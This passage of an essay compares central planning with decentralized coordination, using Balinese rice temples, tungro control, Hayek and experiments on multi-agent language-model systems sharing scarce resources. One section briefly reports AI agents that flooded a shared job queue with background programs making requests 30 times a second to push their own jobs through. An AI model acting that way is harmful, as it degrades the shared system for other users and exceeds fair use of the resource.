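Subaks had reasons to choose different dates because they lie at different points along a river, have different neighbours and receive water at different times. Identical AI agents lack these differences, so a designer may have to create variety by giving them different numbers, random draws or histories. The state's order in the 1970s worked against variety by giving every farmer the same instruction, regardless of where his fields were.

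The farmers also had some room for trial and error, because they could recover from their mistakes. A subak could change its schedule every year, and after a poor choice it and its neighbours usually lost part of one harvest. When every district made the same mistake at once, people went hungry, but the land, the subaks and the temples survived, so the farmers could go back to what had worked. Agents that share a fishery may not be able to undo a mistake, however quickly they learn, because a fished-out stock might never recover.

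## When does central optimization fail, and when does it do better?

A planner who knew everything that a group of agents knew would never have to do worse than they did. The planner could work out what each agent was about to do, order that, and change the plan only where doing so improved the result. This argument applies to ten thousand AI agents as much as to rice farmers. The argument assumes that the planner has all the agents' information in time to use it, pursues the right objective, and has enough computing power to find the best plan, and that the agents fully obey. Whenever central optimization does worse than the agents would have done alone, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

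In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted this reasoning. He wrote that for a planner who knew what people wanted and what resources existed, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but he denied that anybody could know this for a whole society.

### Knowledge that never reaches the planner

Much useful knowledge concerns one place at one moment. Hayek's examples include a shipper who earns his living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such facts change quickly, and they disappear when officials compile statistics, which lump together things that differ. Suppose five rice terraces need 60 units of water each and five need 100. A planner who knows only the average sends 80 to each. The total is right, but five terraces get 20 units they can't use and the other five are 20 short.

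Hayek also recognized that people on the spot know too little about the rest of the economy. In his view, they can learn what they need from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and its users economize, though hardly any of them know why. This works when one number is enough to guide a decision. A Balinese farmer had to know when his neighbours would plant, which he couldn't learn from prices, so he had to meet with them.

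Even careful researchers can miss local knowledge. *A Multi-Method Approach to Study Robustness of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen and Anderies, 2013) describes a model of the Pumpa irrigation system in Nepal, where 140 households farm 70 hectares in six sectors. The farmers switch between four ways of sharing water, including turns of 12 or 24 hours. In the model, these turns were never the best choice. The researchers went back to ask, and learned that the farmers used them only in very specific circumstances. When the researchers added those circumstances, the turns were the best choice in the model too. A central planner who relied on the first version would have abolished the turns, even though they worked in those circumstances.

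Central control can also reduce the knowledge there is to collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the example of a café manager who studies her neighbourhood's tastes. If she owns the café, she can fall out with the franchise's headquarters and still profit from what she learned. If headquarters owns it, she can't, so she has less reason to learn. AI could have a similar effect without any change of ownership. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues, in which people who rely on AI agents learn less for themselves and so add less to shared knowledge.

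### A target that leaves something out

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Suppose each rice crop yields 5 tonnes per hectare. Farmers with plenty of water and few pests plant three crops a year and harvest 15 tonnes, while the others plant two and harvest 10. An official notices that farmers who plant more crops harvest more rice, and orders everyone to plant three. On the second group's fields, the third crop leaves no fallow period, and pests cut every crop to 2.5 tonnes, so these farmers harvest 7.5 tonnes a year instead of 10. Planting more crops had gone with larger harvests only because farmers chose the number of crops to suit their fields.

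Plant breeding provides a real example in the case of tungro, a viral disease of rice spread by leafhoppers. *Epidemiology and Management of Rice Tungro Disease* (Chancellor and Thresh, 1997) collects reports that tungro did little harm in Indonesia in the 1950s and 1960s because most farmers grew resistant rice. From 1969 the government distributed new high-yielding varieties that resisted a bacterial disease, but most of them were susceptible to tungro, which damaged 50,000 hectares in the early 1970s. Tungro had looked unimportant partly because the varieties being replaced were resistant to it.

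### Coordination that the planner cannot see

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments simplify what they manage so they can measure it, and in doing so destroy informal practices that it depends on. In his opening example, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree. The first generation grew well, but the next grew poorly because the clearing had also removed much of what kept the soil fertile.

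Irrigation agencies have made similar mistakes. Janssen and Anderies cite comparative studies in which farmer-managed systems outperformed agency-run ones, although the agencies usually had more modern dams and canals. The farmers' systems were in better repair, more water reached the far end of the canals, and farmers grew more crops a year. Agencies often built without finding out who already held water rights and what rules the farmers followed, so the new canals didn't fit the existing agreements.

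These comparisons probably make the farmers' systems look somewhat better than they were. Farmers' systems that failed long ago can't be studied, and the number of crops a year is the same measure that misled officials in Bali. But neither problem explains why the better-built canals delivered less water to their far ends.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose each new rice variety has a 10% chance of failing, and ten districts each plant one. If they choose different varieties whose failures are unrelated, one district fails on average, and the chance that five or more fail together is about 0.2%. If a planner picks one variety for all ten, one district still fails on average, but there is a 10% chance that all ten fail. The risk of a general famine is far higher even though the planner chooses no worse than anyone else.

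Planting one variety everywhere also makes it more likely to fail against pests. When Indonesian researchers reared leafhoppers continuously on the resistant variety IR54, the insects spread the rice disease tungro to IR54 much more effectively than leafhoppers reared on another variety. In 1980 and 1981, tungro seriously damaged IR36, IR54 and four related varieties, all previously resistant, in Bali and parts of Java.

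A planner who expects to be wrong sometimes can deliberately assign different rice varieties to different districts, and letting farmers choose doesn't guarantee diversity. In 1995 the rice disease tungro spread through Central Java, where a highly susceptible variety called Cisadane was popular. Chancellor and Thresh point out that farmers may not adopt resistant rice if they prefer another kind. The problem there was that farmers didn't follow official advice, which might have been safer.

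### Orders that arrive too late

A delay matters more when conditions change faster. Suppose an office needs three days to receive a report on the river and send back an order. If the river changes every 30 days, the order suits conditions for 27 of them, but if it changes every five days, the order suits them for only two. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's extreme example is rovers on Mars, which have to make many of their own decisions because radio signals take minutes to arrive.

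The Pumpa farmers open all their gates in normal conditions and let everyone take what they need. According to the model, the harvest would collapse if they kept doing this when the river fell to half its usual flow. When water is short, they instead let the sector with the oldest rights take its fill, then the next, and so on. They can switch as soon as they see the river drop. But rules adjusted to past conditions can fail when the climate changes. In the model, a monsoon that comes three or four weeks off schedule could halve the harvest.

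### Which failures occurred in Bali?

The Balinese programme clearly suffered from an incomplete target, which ignored the value of fallow weeks. It also broke up coordination that officials had classified as religion, and it spread one error across the island. Officials were also slow to react because they didn't believe the reports they received.

Bali is weaker evidence for Hayek's point because officials could have collected the knowledge they lacked. Temple leaders could have explained their schedules, and Kremer later gathered enough data on water and pests for his computer model. A better-informed office might have set good planting dates.

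### Rice calendars that officials set

Officials on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi set up something close to such an office. Tungro had affected about 199,000 hectares of Indonesian rice between 1968 and 1984. The Maros Research Institute for Food Crops, a government institute in South Sulawesi, spent years counting leafhoppers in light traps and planting test plots every month. Plots planted when leafhoppers were numerous caught the most tungro, but rice was less vulnerable once it was 60 to 70 days old. The researchers could therefore count back from the expected leafhopper peak to find a safe planting date. Around Maros, that was December or January for the wet season and June or July for the dry season.

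From about 1982 the institute combined these dates with a rotation of resistant varieties and sparing use of insecticide. Every year, researchers, farm advisers, university staff and officials met to recommend dates and varieties for the following year. The recommended dates varied across the province. In the 1993–94 calendar, the wet-season crop began in April or May in one zone and in December or later in the other two. According to a survey for the institute, farmers often followed the dates and the rotation but only sometimes left their fields fallow as recommended.

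Tungro, insecticide use, brown planthoppers and stemborers all declined in South Sulawesi. Tungro struck 12 of Indonesia's 27 provinces in 1984 and 16 in 1985, but *Management strategy to control rice tungro in Indonesia* (Manwan, 1987) reports no serious outbreak in South Sulawesi in those years.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the calendar. In *Epidemiological Study on the Current Status of Rice Tungro Disease*, Rosida, Kuswinanti and colleagues (2020) report that officials stopped applying the scheme strictly by the early 1990s and eventually abandoned it, yet tungro kept falling. By the time of their study, the leafhoppers had adapted to every resistant variety tested. They found no tungro virus in the local weeds and suggest that the disease had nowhere left to survive between crops. The calendar may have helped bring this about, in which case a decade of central scheduling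 had a lasting benefit. But the decline wasn't entirely steady. In *Refining integrated rice tungro disease management*, Burhanuddin, Widiarta and Hasanuddin mention tungro again in 1998, after unusual El Niño and La Niña weather.

Malaysia's campaign is somewhat better evidence for a central calendar. In 1982 tungro affected more than 17,507 hectares there and cost an estimated US$8.8 million. The government began a three-year campaign in response and trained 10,704 farmers to recognize and control the disease in the first three months. It also promoted resistant varieties, insecticides and synchronized planting. The affected area fell to 12,500 hectares in 1983, 3,100 in 1984 and 1,000 in 1985.

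In the Muda irrigation scheme, however, tungro was still spreading in 1983, when it reached 8,655 hectares. The authorities introduced a one-month fallow there in 1984. All of Peninsular Malaysia had only 3,100 affected hectares that year, so Muda's total must have fallen by at least 64%. In 1990, water management problems led farmers to plant at widely different times, and tungro returned, affecting 1,800 hectares. The effect of the fallow can't be separated from that of the resistant varieties and insecticides, but tungro was less widespread when farmers planted at similar times.

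The planners in Sulawesi and Malaysia reduced pest damage by timing crops over a large area, as the water temples did in Bali. Unlike the officials in Bali, they measured the pests and included them in the plan. They also relied mostly on advice and training. Their success shows that central scheduling of rice can work, so Bali's losses are evidence more against planning with a bad objective than against central planning in general.

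### Where the centre has an advantage

One cause of the Malaysian outbreak was that farmers planted at different times, so late fields gave leafhoppers from neighbouring fields somewhere to feed. Irrigation was inadequate, tractors were few and labour was uncertain, and no farmer could have fixed this alone. When an externality is this large, someone who counts everybody's losses may find it worth paying for tractors and canals that no single farmer would buy.

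Central optimization also does better in emergencies, because local adaptation needs time for trial and error. The simulated Balinese subaks took up to ten years to find good schedules. With central coordination, Malaysia reduced the area affected by the rice disease tungro by 94% in three years.

A group may also be stuck with one standard when another would be better. If everyone drives on the left, a driver who switches to the right alone will crash. Driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, so drivers can't reach a better standard by switching one at a time. In September 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on a single morning. The planner needed little local knowledge, only a date that everybody heard about and believed.

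Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that a hub needs only n links to coordinate n agents, compared with n(n − 1) if every agent deals with every other. For ten agents, that is 10 against 90. This overstates the hub's advantage, because the second formula counts each pair twice and the first doesn't; ten agents form 45 pairs. If each agent deals only with its two neighbours in a ring, ten agents need ten links, the same number as with a hub.

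### Could computers replace the market?

Economists have argued about central planning since at least 1920, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that factories and machines could not have real prices unless they were privately owned, and that without those prices no plan could be efficient. In this dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate, Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that a planner would have to solve thousands of equations at once, which they considered impossible in practice.

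The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus. Suppose people want 100 − p units of a good at price p, and factories supply p units. The right price is 50, where supply equals demand. At a price of 20, people want 80 units but factories supply only 20, a shortage of 60. If the planners raise the price by a quarter of the shortage each time, it goes to 35, then 42.5, then 46.25, halving its distance from 50 at every step. But if they change it by the whole shortage or surplus, it jumps to 80, where there is a surplus of 60, then falls back to 20, and keeps alternating between the two forever. Lange later admitted that he had assumed the process would settle.

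In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his answer would now be much shorter: "so what's the trouble?" A computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He added that real markets adjust slowly, overshoot and may never settle, whereas a computer can finish its trial and error before the errors affect anyone. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that its forecasts of what consumers wanted would have to be checked against the market.

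Lange was largely right about computing. The standard method for solving n linear equations takes about 2n³/3 steps, or roughly 670 billion for 10,000 goods, which a modern graphics chip completes in under a second. But somebody still has to supply the numbers in the equations, and Hayek's main objection was that nobody has them all.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection too. Software can now record much of what only local people used to know, and can process far more of it than a human manager could. Walmart's head office may know more about a shop's surplus stock than the shopkeeper does. They describe a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, and ask who should own the cafés to give everyone the best reason to invest effort. Two numbers matter:

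- λ (lambda) is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters runs both cafés together;
- α (alpha) is the share of the value of that effort, as it would be with headquarters' help but only one café, that a manager could achieve alone.

The model divides profits according to what each party adds. The part of a manager's reward that depends on ownership is then proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do, so central ownership is better when λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, for example, joint control must make effort worth more than 1.6 times as much to pass this threshold. Central ownership may still be better below the threshold, because it also gives headquarters a stronger reason to invest.

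With N managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is again 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 20, the threshold is about 6.0. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, the threshold drops to 1.2. In this model, better processing could shift the balance a long way towards central control even if the benefits of coordination stayed the same. The model assumes that the local knowledge can be moved to headquarters. If it can't, the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek would have said.

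Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. A franchise's headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. With good AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without a headquarters. Online marketplaces also show that one company can provide payments and logistics while thousands of sellers make their own business decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards, but expect central decision-making to do better where decisions depend heavily on one another. They also expect people to keep an advantage, though a shrinking one, in rare situations with little data.

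Computers have already taken over some central planning inside firms. In the 1980s, headquarters at the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a program that turned forecasts of customer traffic into instructions for each shop on when to mix dough, bake, call in more staff and hand out free samples. The shop managers' job was to carry out the plan. From 1991, Walmart's system automatically generated orders for each shop, and head office decided what each shop would stock.

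These cases show that central planning by computer can work for thousands of shops with one owner and a clear objective. They are weaker evidence that it beats local decisions, because no one ran comparable shops under both systems. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to market concentration, with single-shop businesses falling from about half of US retail sales and employment to a third between 1977 and 2007. But large chains may have grown because they could demand lower prices from suppliers, not because they planned better. Chopra's fully informed controller achieved the lowest costs in the supply-chain game, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because the controller was simply given all the information that Hayek thought it would lack.

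More capable AI could also make the planner's task harder. If every shop, van and household has an agent that reacts within seconds, the planner has more to keep track of, and it changes faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this problem, which could cancel some of the planner's gain from better information processing. Whether AI helps central planning or decentralized coordination more probably varies by industry, depending on how much decisions interact and how quickly conditions change.

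### Why the best local rules are hard to compute

A designer might try to work out in advance the best rule for each of several agents that will act separately. For example, one designer might write the rules for two robots that share the goal of pushing a box. Talking takes time the robots could spend pushing, so each usually acts only on what it has seen itself. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best pair of rules is far harder than finding the best plan for one controller.

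| Who decides | Difficulty of finding the best plan | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One controller who sees the whole situation | P-complete | The time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size |
| One controller with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | A moderate amount of memory is enough, but known exact methods can take exponential time |
| Two or more agents with separate views | NEXP-complete | No method is fast in every case, and the worst cases probably take more than exponential time |

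These results are for plans with a limited number of steps. The last row applies even when the agents' combined views would reveal the whole situation. A problem can therefore be easy for one controller who sees everything but extremely hard for two agents who can't share what they see.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) give a simpler proof in a paper with the same title, first presented in 2000. It uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor when only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Two agents are each told the position of one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it, without knowing the other agent's square. If the squares are the same, their answers must match, and if the squares are adjacent, the tiles must fit together. The agents can be sure of meeting these conditions only if both use the same complete and correct plan of the floor, so finding perfect rules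 for them means solving the entire puzzle. If the floor is about a million squares wide, its width can be written in about 20 binary digits, but it has about a trillion squares. A single controller who was told both positions would only have to find two suitable tiles.

The difficulty arises because one robot's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen. Each robot's rule must therefore suit everything its partner might have seen, and the designer can't settle one rule before the other. A controller with both robots' views has even more possible plans to choose from, but its problem is easier because it can decide what to do in each situation separately, starting from the last step and working backwards.

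The theorem is about the designer's work of finding rules, so none of this means that agents with local rules perform badly. The designer is a central planner even if the agents later act alone. The theorem also concerns the worst cases, and many real problems are easier. A designer can accept rules that are good enough, but guaranteeing that they are close to the best is, in general, just as hard as finding the best ones.

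Designers can also make the problem easier by limiting how much agents affect one another. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein studied cases in which one agent's actions don't change another's surroundings or observations, and found some useful classes that are much easier to solve. Giving each robot its own box, or each coding agent its own files, brings a task closer to these cases.

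Agents can also share what they know at regular intervals. Bernstein and colleagues describe a method for agents that share every K steps, in which the number of cases to consider grows doubly exponentially with K. If it grew as 2 to the power 2ᴷ, for instance, sharing every second step would give 16 cases and sharing every fifth step would give more than four billion. A practical method exists for agents that share everything at every step, even with a delay of one step. Frequent sharing therefore keeps agents up to date and also shortens the period for which they have to plan without knowing what the others have seen.

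## What do AI agents do when they share a resource and nobody is in charge?

Making AI agents more sophisticated can make them worse at sharing a scarce resource, according to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026). Neil Johnson, a physicist, had seven agents decide hundreds of times whether to ask for one unit of a shared resource, such as a slot at a charging station. When few units were available, the more sophisticated groups usually overloaded the resource more often, meaning that more agents asked for a unit than could get one, but they overloaded it less often when units were plentiful. Whether this shows anything about intelligence depends on how Johnson built the simplest agents.

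### Seven small agents

The resource had C places, where C was between one and six. If C or fewer agents asked for a place, each agent that asked gained a point and each that held back lost one. If more than C asked, the scores were reversed. This is a small version of the El Farol bar problem.

The agents ran on very small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose them because a car or a medical device could run one without an internet connection. Each round, an agent's model received the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4", and gave a probability for each digit that might come next. A program outside the agent, which knew C, added up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. This sum, q, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. The agent then asked with probability

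p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. If q is 0.8, the first asks 80% of the time and the second 20%.

| Level | Agents | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | Ask at random with probability C/7 |
| 2 | Identical, able to learn | Adjust p in response to their results |
| 3 | Different models | Follow their own model's forecast |
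| 4 | Different models, able to learn | Start with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, then adjust it |
| 5 | As level 4, but aware of one another | Also join groups of agents with a similar p |

Johnson calculated the overload for levels 1 and 2. For the other three, he did 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. With up to three places, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. With four or more, levels 4 and 5 had the least, and they had almost none when there was ample room. The overload curves crossed where there were about half as many places as agents.

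At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left alone. Small groups limit how many agents can rush in together. With 15 agents and 6 places, grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4, but with 10 places it raised overload by 8.9 points. Johnson programmed the grouping, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would form such groups on their own.

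He also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. With a single place, level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Most of those wins must have come from staying away, because an agent also wins by holding back from an overloaded resource, and the resource could serve anyone in at most 8.5% of rounds.

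### A baseline that already knew the capacity

Setting seven agents to each ask with probability C/7 requires knowing both the number of places and the number of agents. Johnson knew both when setting up the level 1 groups, but the agents at the other levels never learned either. Under scarcity, the comparison is therefore between a designer who set the right rate in advance and agents that had to find one, so it provides little evidence about whether simple agents are better than clever ones.

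The crossover also has a simpler explanation than the agents' sophistication. At levels 4 and 5, the agents' dispositions average 0.5 at the start. If their models all produce the same forecast q, the agents ask with an average probability of 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, whatever q is. So an average of 3.5 of the seven agents ask, whether there is one place or six. Learning could change this, but Johnson reports that average demand at level 5 stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

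Seven agents that each toss a coin are therefore a useful comparison. Johnson doesn't plot them, but the overload is easy to calculate.

| Places | Overload if each agent asks with probability C/7 | Overload if each agent tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that flip coins do worse than level 1 when the resource has up to three places and better when it has four or more, and Johnson's sophisticated agents cross over at the same point. With one place, the coin-flippers overload the resource about as often as level 5 did. Much of this pattern may arise just because agents who ask half the time will fit into a resource with room for more than half of them. They also leave places unused, which a count of overloads doesn't show. With six places and an average of 3.5 requests, about 2.5 places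 stay empty. The difference between levels 4 and 5 is better evidence, because Johnson ran both with the same random seeds.

Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give all the cars the same cheap software. But the software works only if the right rate is built in, and even then it would overload the stations in about a third of rounds. A city that knows how many cars and stations it has could instead set a timetable that never overloads the stations.

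### Larger models in the same game

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Dhwanil Mori and Johnson tested much more capable models. Groups of three or four agents played for 30 to 100 rounds. This time the agents knew how many players and places there were, and saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. With four agents and two places, groups running on GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by coin toss would have done so in 31.25%.

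Part of the gap comes from the scoring. If two of the other three agents ask, the fourth loses a point whether it asks, because three is too many, or holds back, because there was room for the two that asked. An agent gains by asking when at most one other agent asks, but gains by holding back only when all three others ask. In the Nash equilibrium where all four ask with the same probability, that probability is about 65%, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. The small models therefore behaved much like self-interested players at equilibrium, while the large ones did clearly worse.

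Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reasoned alike and so moved together. They give a formula for how this spreads out demand. If N agents each ask with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ (rho), then

variance of demand = N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If four agents each ask half the time, the variance in the number of requests per round is 1 when they are independent and 2.5 when the correlation ρ between each pair is 0.5. Correlation is a real danger, but it can't fully explain the overload here, because the agents also asked too often. Every overloaded round has at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means an average of at least about 2.2 requests per round for two places, whether or not the requests were correlated.

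Groups of three agents also overloaded a resource that had one place when every agent in the group received the same one- or two-sentence personality. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents told to trust trends in 81% and optimists in 89%. Their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The overload rate differed by up to 64 percentage points between personalities, over three times the gap between large and small models. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the large-model and small-model runs may have contained different mixes of personalities.

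Two of their figures are also hard to reconcile. At 72.5% overload, the average agent must have added to an overload at least 54% of the time. But they place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models in a group of 42 that did so only 21% of the time on average. Even if the other 23 had never added to an overload, the 19 could average no more than 46%. Unless the 72.5% comes from different runs, one of these numbers is wrong. The experiment is decent evidence that models of that generation couldn't find a good rate on their own, but weak evidence that larger ones were worse.

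### Why copies of one model fail together

Agents in Anthropic's experiments often made the same choices. Of 30 agents, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half of the agents made either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those working on similar projects then hit similar failures.

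Copies of a model with the same instructions and the same view of the situation draw their choices from one probability distribution. *Theory of Scene* proves how much this limits them. If two such agents must pick different targets out of eight, they succeed at most 7/8 of the time, and only if the model favours no target over another. To clear all eight targets in four steps without a clash, they succeed with probability at most

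7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27%.

For ten vans and ten slots, the limit is 0.04%. Real models usually pick some options more often than others, which makes clashes more likely. If a model picks one option 60% of the time, two copies both pick it 36% of the time. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, can bring copies closer to the limit but never past it.

Anthropic's agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in a given round by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. People tend to make different mistakes at different times, but these agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which ruined their rewards. In a more varied group, others would still have been cooperating after one early defection. Similarity would have protected everyone if the shared strategy had been to keep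 cooperating.

The job queue also failed because the agents, to get their own jobs through, set up background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. Asking more often improves an agent's own chance but slows the system for the others (an externality), who then have to ask more often too. In the run with 2.4 million requests, only about one in 20,500 succeeded.

### Current models with a die

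Some of the strongest models of late 2026 still get stuck, but one stopped getting stuck when it had a source of randomness. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, placed 81 copies of a model on a grid. Each copy chose one of three roles, as a radio transmitter might choose one of three channels, and every neighbour in the same role counted as a conflict. The agents shared the goal of having no conflicts anywhere on the grid. They had no memory, could not send messages, and saw only their six neighbours' current roles.

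An agent can get stuck before the whole grid is free of conflicts. Suppose three of its neighbours have role A, two have B and one has C, and the agent also has C, so it has one conflict. Switching to B would give it two conflicts and switching to A would give it three, so it keeps C. The neighbour it conflicts with may also keep C for the same reason.

Wang offered each agent a die, a tool that picks a role at random using weights the agent chooses, but did not tell the agents when to use it. After 40 rounds, the groups running on GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each had 17 conflicts left, and the group on Qwen3.8-27B had 22. The group on Claude Opus 5.5 reached zero in 22 rounds, and in 34 from a second starting arrangement. In tests of single agents in the position just described, Claude Opus 5.5 gave average weights of 74% to staying, 26% to the role with one extra conflict and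 0.3% to the worst role. Asked why, it explained that the neighbour in the same role faced the same situation, so the conflict would remain if both stayed. It never rolled the die when it had no conflict, so the group stopped changing roles once it had solved the problem.

Agents don't always need the die to coordinate. In another test, twelve agents travelled in opposite directions along three lanes. Copies of Opus 5.5 sorted themselves into one-way lanes without the die, because a blocked agent that faced the same situation again changed its answer about half the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so about one time in twenty, and an average of about three of its twelve agents were blocked each round without the die, compared with fewer than one and a half with it. Opus 5.5 took longer to settle with the die than without, so extra randomness can also slow coordination.

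Wang ran each condition only once or twice, and these agents shared a goal, unlike Johnson's. Still, the result with Opus 5.5 partly addresses the problem with the baseline, because its agents decided when to take a risk and how much to risk without being given a rate at which to randomize.

### What a shared forum changes

Anthropic suggests that agents could avoid such failures by agreeing on practices and protocols in a central forum. A forum can also help identical agents take turns, because their posts appear in an order. The agents in the job queue could have agreed that each would post its job once and that the system would serve the jobs in order of posting. Two copies with the same model and instructions would then need only to agree on this rule, because the order of their posts would distinguish them.

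*Theory of Scene* found that labels can help agents coordinate if the agents have a rule for using them. Two copies of a Qwen model, one labeled Leader and the other Follower, had ten steps to take eight targets and lost a step whenever both chose the same target. With ordinary reasoning, they succeeded in 41% of trials. They succeeded in 99% when they were instructed to work out one division of the targets from the scene and each take the share for its label.

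Talking alone guarantees much less. The agents that built so many ray tracers and compilers could talk to each other, and so could those in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent can also gain by breaking an agreement. If every other agent posts its job once, an agent that keeps sending 30 requests a second may still get in first, unless the system refuses requests out of turn. For much the same reason, the subaks fined members who took water out of turn. Anthropic says whether a forum works depends on the agents' instructions and motives and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

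### When agents only have to agree

Agents are better at agreeing on a rule than at spreading out without one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model met in random pairs. Each time, both agents chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

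With three of the four models, the whole group used the same letter within about 15 rounds. The fourth, the older Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed at a similar speed. In a version with two letters, an agent that had matched in its first meeting kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. Agents using the slightly more common letter match more often, so more agents keep it, and more of those that fail to match switch to it.

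Groups of Llama 3.1 agents came to favor the letter M, although single copies chose between Q and M about equally. By their third meeting, agents chose M 56% of the time because they responded differently to the same history when the two letters were swapped. The group then amplified this small difference. Nobody would have found it by testing one agent at a time. The choice of letter hardly matters, but agents might settle in the same way on a habit that their designers would have rejected.

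A settled convention can also be fragile. Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, while experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%. Groups running on Llama 3.1 gave up the weaker letter even without committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested populations of 100 to 10,000 agents and found that the share needed levels off as the population grows. An attacker must therefore control more agents in a larger population, but not a larger fraction of them.

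Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have learned the outcome from their training data rather than worked it out, since the experiment is a version of the naming game, a classic model in research on conventions. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters answer that agents still have to adapt to the mixture of letters they meet, and that recognizing a game doesn't prove that a model plays it from memory. Both sides have a point. Where the agents learned to agree makes little difference for predicting whether they will agree on a letter. It matters more for predicting how they will handle problems unlike any in their training, for which the naming game is weak evidence.

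### Harvesting a common pool

A charging station that fills up one day is empty again the next, but overfishing a lake reduces later catches. Suppose a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If five agents take 10 tonnes each per month, the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100, so the agents can catch a total of 600 tonnes in a year. If they take 20 tonnes each, they catch 100 tonnes in the first month and nothing afterwards.

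Most of this research starts from GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In each of up to twelve rounds, five agents privately decide how much to take from a shared resource, such as a fishery or pasture, and then talk. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. The same paper also describes work from 2025 in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained the resource better than short-sighted ones.

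Newer models can still drain a resource they depend on. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each copy had to keep its own electricity running and could not talk to the others. Each had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours by day and needed 10 at night, so together the four were 11 kilowatt-hours short each night. The reserve refilled itself, fastest when it was half full and not at all when it was empty.

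When the reserve could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more per round, all three models preserved it. When it could replace at most 9.2, they emptied it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20, and then had to buy from the grid. If each agent had cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a night, under 5% of what it needed, the reserve would have stayed roughly steady.

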